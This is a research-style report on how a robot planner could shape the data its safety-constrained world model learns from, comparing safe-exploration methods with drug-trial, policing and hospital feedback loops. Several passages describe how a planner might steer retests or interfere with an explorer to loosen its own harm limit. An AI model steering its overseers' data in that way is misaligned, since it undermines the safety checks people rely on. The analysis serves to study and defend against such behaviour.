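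| Evaluator's sure income | Researcher, choosing blindly | Researcher, with information | Evaluator, researcher blind | Evaluator, researcher informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.9 | 75.5 | 44.3 | 46.3 |
| 40 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| 70 | 29.2 | 33.7 | 69.6 | 68.0 |

If evaluators had been fully rational, they would have discounted the selected evidence, leaving researchers worse off when the evaluator's income was 10 or 70. In practice, researchers gained at 40 and 70 and lost almost nothing at 10. Evaluators also gained at 10 and 40, because selection made them more likely to accept projects with one red bin, which were worth more than their income. They lost at 70, where accepting made sense only if both bins were likely to be red. A 5% harm limit resembles this last case because it permits an action only on strong evidence of safety.

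In a separate session, a computer that always followed the strategy took the researcher's place, so evaluators had no doubt about how the researcher would choose. Acceptance then fell from 88% to 37% after blue at 10 and from 65% to 46% after red at 70, and both drops were statistically significant. But when the researcher had private information, these evaluators did not behave significantly differently from those facing human researchers, so the benefit of certainty is tentative. Each group had only 18 evaluators, and the blind rounds always came first, so practice may account for some of the changes.

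The researchers' behaviour is weak evidence of whether a trained planner would steer, because people understand persuasion in a way that a route planner may not. The evaluators' behaviour is more informative, because some warehouse designs would rely on people to review new data before the learner uses it. The evaluators made too little allowance for selection even with only two bins to consider. Reviewers in a warehouse would have a harder task, since they would have to work out what the planner knew and which tests it could have ordered.

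## Experiments with safe exploration and retrained world models

A planner that gathers data to loosen its own constraint isn't necessarily doing anything wrong, and robotics researchers build such planners on purpose. In safe exploration, a robot gathers data about unknown dangers while acting only where it has already established safety with high probability. Each measurement may let it enter places that were previously off limits. But the designers write the rule for choosing what to measure, so these systems can't show whether a planner left to pursue its own objective would choose measurements to loosen its constraint.

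### One algorithm, step by step

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an algorithm called SafeMDP, which starts from a few places known to be safe. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby places tend to be similarly safe, gives each place s a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s) on its safety. The designers also supply L, the maximum rate at which safety can change with distance.

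Suppose the warehouse robot is exploring a mezzanine whose floor varies in strength. It needs a floor that can bear 100 kg, and the strength changes by at most 20 kg per metre. The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. **Find the places known to be safe.** A place s′ qualifies if l(s) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h for some place s that already qualifies, where d is distance and h is the threshold. At point P the floor bears between 150 and 190 kg, so everything within (150 − 100) ÷ 20 = 2.5 metres is safe. The robot must also be able to get there and back without leaving the safe area.
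2. **Find the places that might be safe.** The same sum with the upper bound gives (190 − 100) ÷ 20 = 4.5 metres. The ring between 2.5 and 4.5 metres from P might turn out to be safe.
3. **Choose a measurement.** The algorithm considers only safe places where a good enough reading would open somewhere new, and picks the one with the widest interval. At point Q the floor bears between 130 and 200 kg, so the robot goes to Q.
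4. **Update.** If the reading narrows the interval at Q to 155–175 kg, the safe distance around Q grows from 1.5 to 2.75 metres. If it narrows the interval to 130–150 kg, the safe distance stays at 1.5 metres.

Part of the third step would suit a planner designed to loosen its constraint, because the robot measures only where a favorable result would help loosen it. But among those places, the algorithm picks the most uncertain one, whether or not a favorable result is likely there, and the robot may enter a new area only when the lower bound supports it.

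Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designers can set, the robot never enters an unsafe place and eventually finds every place it could safely confirm as safe, to a chosen precision. The proof requires the smoothness assumptions to be true. It also relies on keeping only the overlap between old and new intervals, so the safe area never shrinks, and a place classified as safe by mistake would stay in it.

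They tested the algorithm on a terrain model of Mars, with a simulated rover that could fail on slopes steeper than 30°. In 525 rounds it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that measured the most uncertain safe place, regardless of whether measuring it could expand the known safe area, stayed safe but covered only a small part. A version that didn't check for a safe way back got stuck, and random exploration attempted an unsafe move. They tuned the model to the terrain and used much narrower intervals than the theorem requires, so the proof didn't guarantee the safety they observed.

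### ActSafe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a planner with a learned world model. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible models. It is pessimistic about safety, so it considers only policies whose total cost stays within a limit under the worst plausible model. Among those policies, it is optimistic about the dynamics and picks the one that could pass through the most unfamiliar situations under some plausible model.

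For example, the data might not show whether the robot needs one metre or two to stop on a wet floor. ActSafe would allow only routes that are safe if the robot needs two, and would choose the one that could reveal most about the floor. After a fixed number of such episodes, ActSafe switches from exploring to earning reward.

The guarantee has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's expected cost stays within the limit. After enough episodes, the policy also comes within ε of the best one in the region that safe expansion can reach. The number of episodes needed can be very large, because the bound on it grows with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

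The proof assumes smooth dynamics, random noise of a known form, a starting set of safe policies, and a model whose uncertainty bounds contain the true dynamics. It also assumes the system is given the safety penalty for each action in each situation. This assumption leaves out much of the warehouse problem, where the learner has to discover which passages harm people.

In two small control tasks, balancing a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe used Gaussian processes and incurred no safety costs over ten episodes of exploration. The same algorithm without the pessimism did incur safety costs. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

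As and colleagues then tested ActSafe on tasks in which the agent sees only images. They replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and used disagreement among the networks to measure uncertainty. A network with random initial weights can't predict what is safe, so every agent first collected 200,000 steps of data, under 5% of the total, without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. Afterwards, ActSafe broke the constraint much less than earlier methods, but its reward was slightly lower than that of the best of them. It still committed some violations, and the theorem doesn't cover this version.

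In three navigation tasks that gave no reward until the robot reached its goal, a constrained planner that collected data by following only the task reward did far worse than ActSafe. The rewards lay outside the region known to be safe, and nothing in the planner's objective led it to expand that region before it had found a reward. A planner that ignores the value of data may therefore stay tightly constrained.

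### Exploring everywhere or only towards a goal

Other methods explore only as far as the task requires. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) define two kinds of exploration for a robot that knows how it moves but not where the hazards are. In maximum exploration, the robot learns the safety constraint wherever it can safely do so. In goal-directed exploration, it learns only what it needs to minimise a loss, such as the distance to a target. Both stay safe with high probability and finish after a bounded number of measurements. Halving the permitted error at least quadruples the bound.

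*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a goal-directed method for robots that may skid or slip. The method keeps a pessimistic set of places that are safe with high probability and an optimistic set of places that further data might show to be safe. It ranks the places that are only in the optimistic set by how close they are to a given target. The robot then takes a measurement within the pessimistic set, choosing a spot that could show whether the highest-ranked place possible is safe. It moves only where it would still have a safe way back after any possible slip, although the version for continuous spaces does not guarantee a return.

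Exploring every zone trains the world model more evenly, but it takes more trips. Suppose the warehouse has 40 zones and the robot's route crosses four. If ruling out a 5% harm rate in a zone takes 59 trips without a bump, testing the route takes 236 trips and testing every zone takes 2,360. Testing only the route gives the learner no new data on the other 36 zones.

If the model estimates each zone separately and keeps untested zones shut, this imbalance is fairly harmless, because the robot needs as much evidence to open a zone on its route as to open any other. The imbalance becomes dangerous when a misspecified model generalizes from one zone to another. The source of the targets also matters. Shinde and colleagues assume that a separate algorithm, which need not consider safety, supplies them. If that algorithm were the delivery planner, the planner would determine what the model learned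 about, although the method would still determine how to test it safely.

Exploring wherever the model is uncertain avoids this dependence. For example, *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, a 2026 paper on safe control, scores a path by the total uncertainty along it, subject to the safety constraints. The score does not depend on which places would be useful to open.

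### Errors that persist and errors that get corrected

If a planner collects data only by doing its job, the resulting bias tends to be the opposite of the one steering would produce. The planner tries actions wrongly predicted to be safe, which corrects those predictions if the sensors record the harm, but it never tries actions wrongly predicted to be harmful, so those errors remain. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect and shows that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones.

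Suppose a warehouse has 200 passages. Half are safe, and in the other half each crossing has a 20% chance of harming someone. The robot scans each passage once from outside, and the scan flags 90% of the dangerous passages and 10% of the safe ones. An unflagged passage has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so the predicted chance of harm per crossing is 2%. That is below the 5% limit, so the robot may use the passage. For a flagged passage the predicted chance is 18%, so the robot may not use it. At the start, the two kinds of error are equal in number, with 10 dangerous passages allowed and 10 safe ones forbidden.

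The robot now crosses every open passage once a day, and the learner shuts a passage after the first recorded harm.

| Day | Safe passages shut | Dangerous passages open, all harm recorded | Dangerous passages open, 10% of harm recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

When the sensors record all the harm, nearly all the dangerous passages are shut by day 20, after harming about 10 people. When the sensors miss 90% of it, two-thirds of the dangerous passages are still open on day 20, and about 33 people have been harmed. The safe passages stay shut in both cases.

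This learner is still a correct Bayesian. In the long run, with full recording, it gives 100 passages a 90% chance of being dangerous, 10 a 100% chance and 90 a chance near zero. The average is 50%, the same as before any scans. The bias is in which passages are open, since the limit shuts 110 although only 100 are dangerous.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the effect doesn't require complete avoidance. Suppose a learner takes two measurements of a quantity with mean zero and standard deviation one. If they average above zero, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. The average of all the measurements then has an expected value of −0.141, and it is below zero for 58.7% of learners. Low early measurements keep more weight in the final average because fewer new ones follow. Bayesian learners are unbiased on average, but more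 than half still end up too pessimistic if the prior and the measurements follow normal distributions.

The bias reverses if the learner takes more data after a poor start than after a good one. With ten more measurements after a poor start and one more after a good start, Denrell's formula gives a bias of +0.141. A planner could use this to bias a learner that takes simple averages, even though every measurement would be genuine. The planner would keep retesting the passages that looked dangerous and leave alone those that looked safe.

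Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the hot stove effect, but makes learners persist longer with options that really are bad. A learner that shut a passage only after a second bump would wrongly shut fewer passages because of isolated accidents, but it would have to bump twice before shutting a bad one.

### World models that expect success

The hot stove effect depends on the model staying cautious about actions the planner hasn't tried, but neural world models are often too optimistic about them. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of world models for robots, includes a recording in which a robot arm fails to lift a milk carton. Given the same situation, a video model produced a clean, physically plausible lift. The paper attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed. In such a model, missing data about failures makes untried actions look safer.

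A planner can then exploit the errors without aiming to change the model. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a planner entirely inside a frozen world model. Some of its failures to pick up a cube came from grasps that missed, although the model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. The researchers ran the planner in the simulator, retrained the world model on those runs, including the failures, and then retrained the planner.

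Sommer and Schilling repeated this for up to two rounds with two kinds of world model. The success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with the first and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the second. Doing nothing would have succeeded 56% of the time, so they also report how much of the gap between 56% and 100% the planner closed. That share rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with the first model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with the second. False grasps became much rarer in the first model, but they say that retraining reduces exploitation without eliminating it.

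A planner's own failures may also be a poor sample of what can go wrong. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) compares two sets of failures for training a robot's world model. One had 140 fresh failures by the robot's policy, and the other had 140 failures that the researchers constructed by replaying a run up to some point and then changing the actions. Each set was combined with the same 580 successful runs. On 484 new cases, the model scored successes higher than failures by only 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures, but by 0.124 after training on the constructed ones.

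This result favours collecting failures deliberately, though less strongly than it appears from the numbers. The test cases were also constructed failures, so the training set of deliberately collected failures resembled them more closely. The two training sets also differed in the type and timing of their failures, and the paper doesn't conclude that a policy's own failures are useless in general.

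Other researchers combine data from several sources. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses random disturbances to produce a broad range of crude failures, and partly trained versions of the policy to produce failures that nearly succeed. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) adds 8,000 failed runs with noisy actions, which made its model less likely to falsely predict success. The resulting policy's average success rate rose only from 17.3% to 18.5%, less than the variation between runs.

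Tests on a planner's usual routes can make retraining look better than it is. In *Rollback* (2026), retraining cut a world model's image error on a curling task from 19.52 to 12.96. But the policy had collected the 64 test episodes, and the retrained model had been trained on them. The result shows that the model learned from the policy's runs, but not that it improved elsewhere. Success rates are also too coarse a check. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that models that tracked policies' success rates well could still be wrong about which failures occurred and when. Enforcing a harm limit requires those details because the limit applies to particular actions.

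How long an update lasts also affects what a planner could gain from it. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a world model that updates itself after every action but returns to its original version at the start of each episode. A planner could influence such a model only until the episode ends. The reset also erases anything the model learned about dangers. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) keeps the updates and trains the world model on each round's successes and failures together with older data. The policy trains only on successes. If developers trained the world model that way too, they would bias it toward predicting success.

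As in the earlier retraining experiments, none of these planners had a harm limit or was rewarded for how the next version of the model turned out.

### Confounding in data the agent collects

The way a planner acts can bias a model even when the data includes everything the planner observed. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *IADD-TR*, give the example of a self-driving car that accelerates near the start of its route and brakes near the end. In its data, braking is correlated with being far along the route, so a model trained on limited data could learn that braking moves the car forward.

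In their remedy, the model predicts each step in two stages, first what the action changes and then what would happen anyway. To help it tell these apart, the system replaces a random 10% of the agent's actions with no action. These replacements count toward the normal data budget, so the agent takes no extra steps.

The method was tested in a simple simulation that recorded the true state just after each action. Raising the share of blank actions from 0% to 10% cut the model's error about that state by about 91%, and raising it to 40% cut the error by 99.7%. The error in predicting the next state, which developers normally measure, barely changed. So a model can predict well on familiar data and still be wrong about what its actions do. The test used a single random seed, and the simulation fitted the method's assumptions exactly.

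In the warehouse, random pauses would be an easy way to distinguish the robot's effects from other movement. They would provide little data about unvisited passages, and the designers would have to prevent the robot from pausing in front of a moving forklift.

### Model uncertainty as a warning of risk

In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested whether a world model's own uncertainty could keep a planner away from danger, using a simulated robot that had to cross an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner's score included a penalty. In one version, the penalty was the disagreement among several copies of the world model. The other versions used the distance to the nearest obstacle, the time until a collision, or a small network trained on records of past collisions.

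| Penalty | No weight | Medium weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Network trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The figures are collision rates over 200 episodes each. Penalising disagreement made the robot crash more often. Disagreement barely correlated with closeness to a collision (below 0.15), because the copies disagreed where the robot's movements were hard to predict, often in open space. The penalty pushed the robot towards predictable places, including narrow gaps between obstacles.

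This is consistent with ActSafe, which limits the worst predicted harm instead of penalising disagreement between copies of the world model. Suppose the copies' predictions of where the robot will end up on an open floor differ by a metre, but all the copies predict that it will hit nobody. In a narrow aisle, their predictions differ by at most a few centimetres, but all predict an 8% chance of harm. A penalty on disagreement favours the aisle, while a 5% limit on the worst prediction rules out the aisle and allows the open floor. The worst-case limit still fails if every copy is wrong in the same way.

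A planner could also easily reduce a penalty on uncertainty by driving a route repeatedly, which makes the model more certain about the route whether or not it is safe. Wang recommends checking any warning signal against recorded harm before relying on it. He limits the finding to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and harm begins abruptly, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better elsewhere. A warehouse with blind corners resembles the setting where these penalties failed.

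### Who should collect the data

Designers could have the planner collect the data, have a separate explorer collect it, or use a schedule that depends on neither. The example of the 200 passages allows a rough comparison of these options. As before, the first scan leaves 90 safe and 10 dangerous passages open. Suppose the robot can repeat the scan from outside, with errors that are independent from scan to scan. A passage is open if it has more clean scans than flags, and shut otherwise.

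A planner optimized only for deliveries would rescan the 100 shut passages but not the open ones. An explorer rewarded for reducing uncertainty would rescan all 200, because a 10% chance of danger is as uncertain as a 90% chance. It would then scan a third time wherever the first two results disagreed. A fixed schedule would scan every passage twice more, in random order. The last row shows a schedule that tests the shut passages by sending the robot through them until the limit opens them or someone gets hurt.

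| Who chooses | Extra tests | Safe passages open | Dangerous passages open | People harmed by the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Planner | 118 scans | 98.1 | 10.9 | 0 |
| Separate explorer | 236 scans | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Fixed schedule | 400 scans | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Trial crossings | 584 crossings | 100 | 13.2 | 87 |

The planner ends up with 109 open passages and the explorer with 100, so the planner does better by its own objective if it chooses the scans. It gains this advantage by never checking the passages it can already use, not by biasing any individual test. If the sensors record all harm, each dangerous passage left open harms one person on average before the learner shuts it. The explorer's additional 118 scans would therefore prevent about eight injuries.

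The trial crossings show why safe-exploration methods measure only from places already known to be safe. Randomising the robot's actions is a poor way to learn about harm if those actions can cause it. Random actions can also be wasteful. In one test by As and colleagues, an agent that explored with uniformly random actions didn't learn a good enough model to solve the task, while ActSafe did.

The fixed schedule needs about 70% more scans than the explorer for the same result, because it keeps testing passages whose status is already fairly clear. But it doesn't depend on the world model's uncertainty estimates. If the model's predictions about a group of passages were wrong but had high confidence, an explorer might never visit those passages, while the schedule still would. Designers could combine the two by giving most of the scans to the explorer and reserving a random share, much as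 Liang and colleagues reserve 10% of actions.

A separate explorer also needs its own harm limit and time on the robot, and the planner loses deliveries while the explorer works. This could give the planner an incentive to interfere, for example by accepting deliveries that keep the robot away from passages due for a scan. The designers would have to put scans ahead of deliveries in the robot's timetable.

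## Observations of institutions and deployed prediction systems

Many institutions learn from evidence that someone else chose, and many deployed prediction systems learn from data that their own predictions have shaped. In only some of these cases does anyone collecting the data want a particular conclusion. Each case has something like a planner and a learner, though none has every part of the warehouse robot.

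| Case | Who or what shapes the data | What learns from the data | Nearest thing to a harm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | The company | The regulator and doctors | The approval standard |
| Predictive policing | The rule that assigns patrols | The crime forecast | None |
| Hospital risk models | Doctors who act on warnings | The risk model | The cutoff for a warning |
| Products retrained on their own use | The agent or robot | The training procedure | None |

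### Drug companies that run their own trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results. In Henry and Ottaviani's approval model, the company also publishes everything. In practice, companies have often left trials out of the journals, so researchers can compare the FDA's complete record with the selected one in the journals.

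In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner's group compared the FDA's judgments of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published results. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive. Journals published 37 of those but only 14 of the other 36, according to NEJM Clinician, and 11 of those 14 articles presented the result as positive. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that 94% of the trials in the literature looked positive, compared with 51% by the FDA's count.

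Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) added 30 trials of four newer antidepressants in an update with the same title. The effect sizes below are differences between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-positive trials that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Effect size in FDA records | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

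The update counts one more of the older trials as non-positive. Journals did not accurately report eight of the newer trials. Six of these were never published, and a single article pooled the other two, using a different method for handling patients who dropped out. The pooled result was statistically significant, but the two separate results, which the article gave on the fifth page of its results section, were not.

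The gap has narrowed, but four drugs are a small sample. Five of the six missing trials tested vilazodone, and the two newest drugs showed no bias. The difference in effect size also disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved.

Doctors who rely on journals are like the learner that received only the silent recording. The FDA has the complete record, so leaving a trial unpublished does not loosen the approval standard. But the FDA still has to allow for how many trials the company ran. It approved vilazodone with two positive trials and five negative ones. An ineffective drug with a 2.5% chance of passing any one trial would pass two out of two 0.06% of the time, but at least two out of seven 1.2% of the time, about 19 times as often.

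Journals might prefer positive results whoever paid for the trial, so the gap between the two records does not show that the companies' interests caused it. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs with different funders. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

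Most of this effect seems to come from which trials get published. A good result raised the chance of publication much more for sponsored drugs than for unsponsored ones. Oostrom used data on 77 unpublished trials to estimate how including the missing trials would change the effect. The sponsorship effect falls by about half if each of the 77 represents four trials, and by about 90% if every trial in the data, published or not, represents four. Measured features of trial design, such as dosage and length, explain only about 4% of the effect, although the margin of error runs from −38% to 45%.

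This is good evidence that an interested party can change what a learner concludes by selecting its evidence. But it mainly concerns withheld records, whereas the planner's influence comes from choosing tests. Oostrom also finds that companies choose weaker drugs to compare with their own, which is a choice of test, but the 49% figure excludes this effect because it compares trials of the same drugs. The only evidence on the constraint itself is Oostrom's rough estimate that properly discounting sponsored results would mean about 10% fewer psychiatric drug approvals and 8% to 18% fewer prescriptions.

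The comparison between funders shows that having an interest matters, but not what anyone intended in a particular trial.

### Whether registration closed the gap

Registration requires a company to announce a trial before enrolling patients, so outsiders can at least see when a result is missing. The US public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to register most drug trials and report their results.

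Two studies compare trials from before and after the law, using trials that supported newly approved drugs. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) covers 142 trials of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* covers 183 trials of drugs for heart disease and diabetes.

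| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric trials on the registry | 64% | 100% |
| Non-positive neuropsychiatric trials that journals reported accurately | 12 of 29 | 5 of 6 |
| Neuropsychiatric trials the FDA judged positive | 71% | 85% |
| Heart and diabetes trials on the registry | 70% | 100% |
| Published heart and diabetes trials that agreed with the FDA | 84% | 97% |
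| Heart and diabetes trials the FDA judged positive | 76% | 91% |

Reporting clearly improved, although six non-positive trials are too few to show that the neuropsychiatric problem is gone. The rise in positive results is harder to interpret. Both samples end with approvals in 2014, so the later trials come disproportionately from drugs that succeeded quickly. Companies might also have responded by running trials that were more likely to succeed, which registration does not prevent.

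Publicly funded trials showed the opposite pattern. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials funded by a US government institute. According to The Publication Plan's *Likelihood of “negative” publications from large NHLBI clinical trials* (2015), 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, and registration was strongly associated with the change. One possible reason is that researchers who had named their main outcome in advance could no longer pick a more flattering one afterwards.

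Oostrom finds that the sponsorship effect shrank after 2005 and was smaller in registered trials. But lawsuits, publicity and changing norms were also pushing companies towards openness, and before-and-after comparisons cannot separate these causes. Enforcement was also weak, as Turner and colleagues report that the US government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

Registration can also show that a result is missing without supplying it. Oostrom's data contained results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Numbering the robot's recordings in advance would likewise show which ones were missing but not what they contained, and the planner could still order a test that never finds fumes.

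### Patrols that follow the forecast

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, and the police send more patrols there. The officers record the crimes they find, and those records feed the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls.

Suppose one officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn starts with some balls for each. Every day, the model draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball for that area. A visit finds a crime with probability λ_A in area A and λ_B in area B. If the urn holds n_A and n_B balls, the next ball added belongs to A with probability

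n_A × λ_A ÷ (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

For the urn to reflect the relative crime rates, each added ball would need to be an A ball with probability λ_A ÷ (λ_A + λ_B). The extra factors n_A and n_B appear because an area with more balls gets more visits, and more visits lead to more discovered crime.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split of patrols settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. If each area starts with one ball, every split is equally likely. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with the 11% rate.

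The urn could take a very long time to converge. By the formula above, if the areas start level, the 11% area's count of balls would have to grow about 31-billion-fold before it got 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck would matter more than a difference of one percentage point. Convergence can be much faster if the crime rates differ more, or if the model drops or discounts old records.

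Most systems also use crimes that residents report. Ensign and colleagues assume that these reports do not depend on patrols. The last column below applies their formula when both kinds of record count equally and both reflect the true rates.

| Areas compared | Correct share for the area with more crime | Long-run share, patrol records only | Long-run share, half residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
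| Crime rates of 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland: most recorded crime and second most | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland: most recorded crime and a random area | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

The correction is to discard more records from the places that get more patrols. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime, and patrols go to A 90% of the time and B 10%. Then 90% of the crimes that patrols find will be in A. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves equal numbers. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to how often patrols visit its area would have the same effect, much like the reweighting of areas A and B in the warehouse. Police forces could apply either correction to the data going into a program without changing the program.

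Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on the method behind PredPol, a commercial forecasting program. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times, retraining each day on the previous 180 days of records. Without the correction, the split of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct values, whereas the corrected split fluctuated around those values.

Only the starting counts come from police records. Oakland police recorded 609 incidents in the area with the most, 379 in the next and 7 in the randomly chosen area. The "true" crime rates are estimates of drug use derived from health surveys. The patrols, the crimes they find and the feedback are all simulated, because Oakland's use of PredPol is hypothetical in this study. The top area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the randomly chosen one, but only about 1.6 times the estimated drug use. Uneven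 patrols could explain this difference, but they may have had causes other than a forecast.

In the model, the patrol rule gains nothing from the next forecast, so a severe distortion can arise without a motive. A police force that wanted to keep its patrols in area A could also produce the same log.

The urn model goes wrong because it counts crimes without dividing by visits. A learner that did divide would arrive at 10% and 11%, as long as both areas kept getting visits. A harm limit would reverse the direction of the loop, because it sends the robot away from places with many recorded harms. If the warehouse learner counted bumps without dividing by trips, and discarded old ones, it would eventually rate any area the robot avoided as safe. Dividing by visits assumes that patrols find crime equally well everywhere. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail otherwise, just as more trips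 could not correct for cameras that missed most bumps at night.

### Hospital models whose warnings work

A hospital risk model is closer to the warehouse example, because its warnings usually depend on a cutoff. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When it gives a warning, doctors may give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure may never fall. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk.

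Suppose a model warns above a risk of 25% and correctly predicts 40% for a group of patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes what follows with two quantities, namely how much a warning raises the chance of treatment and how often treatment prevents the harm. If they are 75% and two-thirds, and none of these patients would otherwise have had the treatment, the recorded rate of harm falls to

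40% × (1 − 0.75 × 2/3) = 20%

A model retrained on these records without accounting for treatment would predict 20% and stop warning. If doctors then stopped giving the extra treatment, the rate would return to 40%, and the next retraining would bring the warnings back. The warehouse model retrained on only the latest month of trips cycled similarly.

This calculation shows how accurate records could lead a hospital to loosen a safety threshold even though everyone involved wants to prevent harm. Treatment, unlike a choice of where to look, changes what happens to the patient. To correct for that effect, the hospital would need to record who received treatment and know how well the treatment works. Here it would divide 20% by 0.5 to get back to 40%. The correction is harder when some patients would have had the treatment anyway, or when other changes in care extend it to patients who had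 no warning.

A prediction can also help make itself true. If a model predicts that a patient is unlikely to survive and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient's death will appear to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies which models can cause harm while still looking accurate. It also finds that a model may become worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients because its use has helped them. Accuracy measured after deployment can therefore mislead about whether a model helps or harms patients.

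Retraining is simpler when predictions cannot affect the outcomes. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model of which emergency patients a hospital would admit, using records from 2018 to 2023. The model's average probability of ranking a random admitted patient above a random non-admitted patient was 0.875 without retraining and about 0.89 with retraining every three or six months. The simulated predictions could not have changed anyone's care, so the result shows the benefit of newer data when predictions do not influence the data later used for retraining.

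### Products that retrain on their own use

Developers have recently described updating robots and software agents on data from the agents' own work. An agent's behaviour then helps determine what it learns next, but the training mostly changes the agent's policy rather than a separate world model.

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that restock groceries and brew tea, among other tasks. The robots share one policy, which trains on their successes and failures and on human interventions, and they periodically receive the updated version. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%. The system also learns to estimate how well an action will turn out, which is the closest thing it has to a world model. But a run scores one if it ends in success and zero otherwise, so damage along the way would lower the score only if it made the task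 count as a failure.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) selects its data more strictly. Up to 96 robots work on the same task, and operators label each run a success or a failure. The training procedure imitates actions only from successful runs. It takes a clip of up to three seconds from shortly before the recorded end of each failed run, finds similar moments in successful runs and trains more on those. The success rate for packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. This selection suits a policy, which should copy what works, but it would make a world model too optimistic.

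In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), one component decides when to use a scripted motion and when to call a learned policy. The system then trains the policy on correctly performed skills from the logs, including those from runs that failed overall. As in the warehouse, one component's choices influence what another learns, but here the second component chooses movements rather than predicting harm.

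The fastest updates are in Cursor, a code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should show it only when p is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. But when the model shows nothing, it gets no evidence about whether the user would have accepted. As with the passages that the robot never enters, a mistaken decision to show nothing could persist, although some randomness in the model's behaviour helps to correct it.

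Cursor also retrains Composer, an agent that writes and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release.

| System | Who or what selects the data | How often the model changes | Checks described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 16 robots | Robots' runs and human interventions | Periodically during use | Success rates on eight tasks |
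| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Operators label runs, and the algorithm keeps successes | Repeatedly during use | 120 trials per task on robots that supplied no training data |
| Cursor Tab | The model decides when to suggest, and users accept or reject | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Acceptance rate |
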